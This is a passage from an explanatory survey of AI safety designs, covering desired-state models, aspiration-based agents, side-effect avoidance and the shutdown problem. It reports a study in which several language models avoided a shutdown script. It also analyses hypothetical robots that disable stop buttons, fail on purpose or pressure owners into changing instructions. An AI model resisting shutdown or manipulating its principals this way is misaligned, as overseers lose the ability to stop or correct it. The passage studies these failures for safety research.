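$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal{V}(s')\big),$$

where $f$ is what the step adds to each total and $\mathcal{V}(s')$ is the set of totals achievable from the next state. If the aspiration doesn't overlap with the achievable set at the start, the goal is impossible, and the agent can detect this before it moves. Otherwise it adjusts the aspiration after each step so that the rest of the task remains possible. Dima and colleagues prove that this always fulfils the original aspiration, provided that the world model is correct, the number of states is finite, and the agent never returns to an earlier state. The method doesn't rank failures, though, so after a flood someone would have to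 supply a new goal.

### Side effects

People who ask a robot to move a box also want it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into anyone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, explains that most methods at the time measured side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It mentions another possible baseline, a past state that people consider desirable.

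That second baseline is close to a desired-state model. A reward that covers only the box is the same whether or not the vase breaks, but a picture of the room after the job shows the vase intact, even if nobody thought to mention it. This works only if the context includes the room's current state. A general model of tidy living rooms gives high probability to rooms with and without vases, so a robot could break the vase, sweep up the pieces and still match the model.

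#### What the state of a room reveals

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that the current state contains information about people's preferences because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

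Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid\theta).$$

The sum covers every course of events $\tau$ that could have ended in $s_0$. RLSP assumes that Alice nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when it isn't. The robot stores what it infers from the state $s_0$ as a reward, then maximises a weighted sum of that reward and the reward for its instruction.

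Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds against three alternatives. One only follows the instruction. Another also penalises any difference from the starting state. The third, relative reachability, penalises making other states harder to reach.

| Did the robot do what Alice wanted? | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
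| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collect apples without an instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, when instructed | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, without an instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Penalising any change is the closest of these to using the starting state as the target. It protected the vase, but it made the robot break the toy train immediately, because a moving train keeps changing the state. The battery tests show that penalties can also discourage welcome changes. Alice had already used one battery to keep the train running, and RLSP inferred that she would want to use the other, but both penalties counted using it as damage.

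RLSP failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, because an intact vase was then no evidence of what she wanted. When RLSP wasn't given Alice's starting position, its simulations included routes that passed the vase, and it learned to avoid the vase. It also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has been active. If the estimate is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates her interest in apples, since someone who collected only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

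#### Learning from one state in more complex settings

These experiments used hand-written features and a known model of the environment. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced part of this with neural networks. Its method, Deep RLSP, learns the features, then simulates backwards from the observed state to guess what the person did. It still uses a simulator to run events forwards.

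They also tested a shortcut that rewards the agent for resembling the observed state and ignores how that state came about. In the battery world, the shortcut treated using up batteries as something people don't want. A robot trained with the shortcut collected apples less effectively than one trained with Deep RLSP, because it was also rewarded for staying where it had started.

On simulated robots, the shortcut sometimes did better than Deep RLSP. Given one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, the shortcut scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730, while the agent that supplied the snapshot scored 13,361. Running is evidently easy to recognise from one state because the state includes the speeds of the joints. Given one snapshot of a balanced pendulum, however, the shortcut scored 6 out of 1,000, while Deep RLSP averaged 303 over three runs with very uneven scores. Deep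 RLSP also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well from one snapshot, while the shortcut produced nothing similar.

Inferring a reward brought back the problem of optimising a learned score too hard. For the balancing and jumping skills, Lindner and colleagues trained a new policy at length on the inferred reward, and it behaved worse than the policy they had learned while inferring that reward.

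A single state can mislead in other ways. Lindner and colleagues point out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, not because he likes the mess. Shah and colleagues note that people need oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want it.

In the kitchen, a desired-state model trained on last year's photographs might have the robot put away a new high chair. If the model were conditioned on the current state, the robot would leave the chair where it is, but it might also leave yesterday's spill. To treat the two differently, the agent needs to know what people generally want in a kitchen or how each thing got there.

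When an agent can't predict which changes people will mind, another option is to undo them. Software agents sometimes delete files they should have kept or write wrong entries to a database. *Planarian* (2026) treats the ability to roll the system back after such mistakes as a requirement for running these agents safely. Rolling back restores a saved copy of the system, which serves as a desired state that the agent doesn't have to learn. Physical damage, such as a broken vase, can't be undone this way.

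### Stopping the agent

In AI safety, a *corrigible* system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and doesn't deceive them or undermine their ability to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a narrower version of corrigibility by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

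A desired-state model can easily meet the first requirement because its goal already depends on context. If the context includes a pressed button, the desired state can be one in which the robot is switched off. Thorstad describes a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. The dog's preference changes with the request, and a desired-state model can learn to change its goal in the same way.

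The requirement not to interfere with the button is harder to meet. Thornley proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy six conditions, it will reliably block the button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after the button is pressed, it will press the button itself. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering, not the act itself. None of the conditions concerns how the agent stores its goal.

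For example, suppose a robot finishes tidying the kitchen every day except the 10% of days when someone switches it off first. Its model learned from examples that included these interruptions, so the model gives a tidy kitchen a probability of 0.9 and an untidy one 0.1.

| The robot's choice | Tidy days | Expected log-probability (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
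| Leave the button alone | 90% | −0.33 | 0 |
| Disable the button | 100% | −0.11 | 0.11 |

An agent that maximises expected log-probability disables the button. It would also collect spare batteries, extra keys or anything else that made a tidy kitchen more likely, just as an agent maximising a critic's score would. An agent that matches the distribution leaves the button alone, because the model assigns some probability to failure. Thornley's theorem doesn't cover this agent, because one of its conditions is that a higher chance of a better result is always at least as good as a lower one, and a matching agent prefers a 90% chance of success to certainty.

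This tolerance is fragile because it depends on the model's probability matching how often people leave the robot on. If the model gives a tidy kitchen a probability of 0.99, the matching agent disables the button too, because that gives a divergence of 0.01, compared with 0.14 if it leaves the button working. If the probability is 0.9 but people start switching the robot off on 30% of days, the agent has a reason to prevent two thirds of the interruptions. If they stop switching it off, the agent has a reason to fail on purpose or press the button itself.

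Matching by sampling has another weakness, which is that the robot makes no allowance for failure once it has drawn a target. If it draws "tidy" on 90% of days, then on those days a robot capable enough to plan around the button has a reason to disable it, because it is pursuing only a tidy kitchen.

### Aspirations instead of maximisation

Aspirations avoid some of this fragility because they accept a range of results. Dima and colleagues show how to express a goal such as "the kitchen should be tidy with a probability of at least 0.6". Both choices in the table satisfy this goal, so the robot doesn't need to disable the button or fail on purpose. But the goal still allows the robot to disable the button, so something else has to decide between the acceptable policies.

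Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this. The agent could prefer actions similar to those people usually take. It could also avoid situations in which it would be able to make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. They measure this ability by the largest entropy that the agent could give the future course of events,

$$H(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the corresponding amount after taking action $a$. A robot with keys to the whole building could cause more varied kinds of disorder than one confined to the kitchen, so this criterion works against gathering resources. They advise against minimising any of these measures strictly, since that would be another form of extreme optimisation. Choosing at random among adequate actions may also help, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

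The guarantee covers only averages. Suppose an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, and it can go to a small shop that sells up to 8 or a wholesaler that sells between 12 and 20. The algorithm can aim for 8 at the shop half the time and 12 at the wholesaler the other half, which averages ten even though the agent never buys ten on any one trip. This would be dangerous with higher stakes. For example, an agent told to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could satisfy the aspiration by choosing at random between an ice age and extreme heating. To rule this out, the designer also has to limit how much the outcomes vary.

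The algorithm also relies on policies that push the totals towards their extremes to work out what is possible. It mixes actions to stay between the extremes rather than simply carrying out these policies. Dima and colleagues tested one part of the algorithm, the search for these policies, on small random environments with two actions per step. They didn't test whether the safety criteria make agents safer or more willing to accept shutdown.

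### Keeping options open

Giving up maximisation doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to survive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can get a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a maximiser survives in four of them because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

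The same tendency appears in agents that choose outcomes with probability proportional to $e^{u}$. An agent does this when it samples from a desired-state model and always reaches its target. If the three outcomes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in some order, survival is more likely than death in four of the six orders. An agent that picks at random among all outcomes with a utility of at least 3 survives for certain in two orders and half the time in the other four, so it never favours death. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for quantilizers with a uniform trusted distribution, and even for agents that minimise utility. The tendency grows with the number of options that survival leaves open. If staying alive leads to 500 times as many outcomes of the same kind as death does, at least 500 times as many goals favour survival as favour death.

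Turner and Tadepalli's results count all rearrangements of a goal equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. The results also require that changing the goal can redirect the agent towards the larger set of outcomes. DQN, for example, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward outside that room could draw it out. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect and so to show a stronger tendency towards the larger set, but they call this speculation. They prove theorems and analyse games but don't train any agents.

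Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach its goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. To show that AI would take control from humanity, an argument has to show that agents would want power enough to accept the harm. A detailed desired-state model might capture some of these competing values, but only those that appear in its description of the state. For example, it might give a low probability to scenes in which people are hurt.

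*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that an agent's options can't all be ranked by how useful they are for many goals, so this kind of usefulness often can't predict what the agent will do. According to the paper, it should predict better when agents have a chance to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

The most direct tests of resistance to shutdown use language models, which aren't clear examples of either design. In a 2026 study recounted by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to comply reduced these rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively, and telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction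 reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind had eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Wording can therefore have a large effect, but none of the tasks involved serious harm.

### Tampering with the context

A desired-state model depends on its context, so an agent may gain by influencing that context. Suppose the robot has been told to tidy the kitchen, and its planner keeps this goal fixed while it considers the future. A new instruction would then lead the robot away from the goal, so it has a reason to avoid hearing one and might keep its microphone away from the owner.

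If the designer instead scores each future state by the instruction in force at that time, the robot can gain by getting the instruction changed. Suppose there are 20 equally good ways to tidy the kitchen, each with a probability of 0.05, and only one state that satisfies "leave everything as it is". Even a perfectly tidy kitchen scores $\ln 0.05\approx -3.0$ under "tidy the kitchen", while doing nothing scores $\ln 1=0$ under "leave everything as it is". The robot would score higher if it got the owner to switch to the second instruction, perhaps by annoying them. A critic that takes the instruction as an input can create the same incentive, depending on how its scores compare across instructions.

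Neither incentive matters unless something in the agent or its training connects its actions to later contexts. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah suggests a goal-conditioned policy with common sense. It would follow requests without stopping people from making new ones, because it would understand that they don't want to be stopped. Shah says we can't yet rule out such a system, but he doesn't claim to know how to build one.

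### Agents that never simulate being stopped

A commenter on Shah's essay proposes a system that answers questions from its world model but never considers what its answers will cause. The commenter argues that it couldn't deceive or manipulate anyone, because that requires modelling the effects of its own output, but regards building it as an open problem.

A goal-conditioned policy that acts without rollouts doesn't predict that someone is about to press a button, so it can't plan to stop them. It also can't plan to protect the button, and it may block the button by accident, just as it may knock over a glass.

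Another commenter doubted that designs without explicit goals would be as safe or useful as their supporters hope. The commenter argued that researchers already have a theory of goal-directed agents, and that these agents are efficient without extra work, so competition might push other designs towards the same behaviour. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, although people might underestimate the risk and build it anyway.

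Training can also favour avoiding shutdown even when no simulation is involved. Suppose a robot learns from 100 recordings, and in 10 of them its arm happens to be in front of the stop button, so nobody presses it. In the other 90, people stop the robot 30% of the time. If the designer keeps only the recordings in which the robot finished the job, 73 remain, and the share in which the arm blocks the button rises from 10% to about 14%, although no recording shows the robot deliberately blocking it. Repeated rounds of practice and selection would raise that share further. Keeping the interrupted recordings, with the robot switched off as their desired state, would remove this particular bias.
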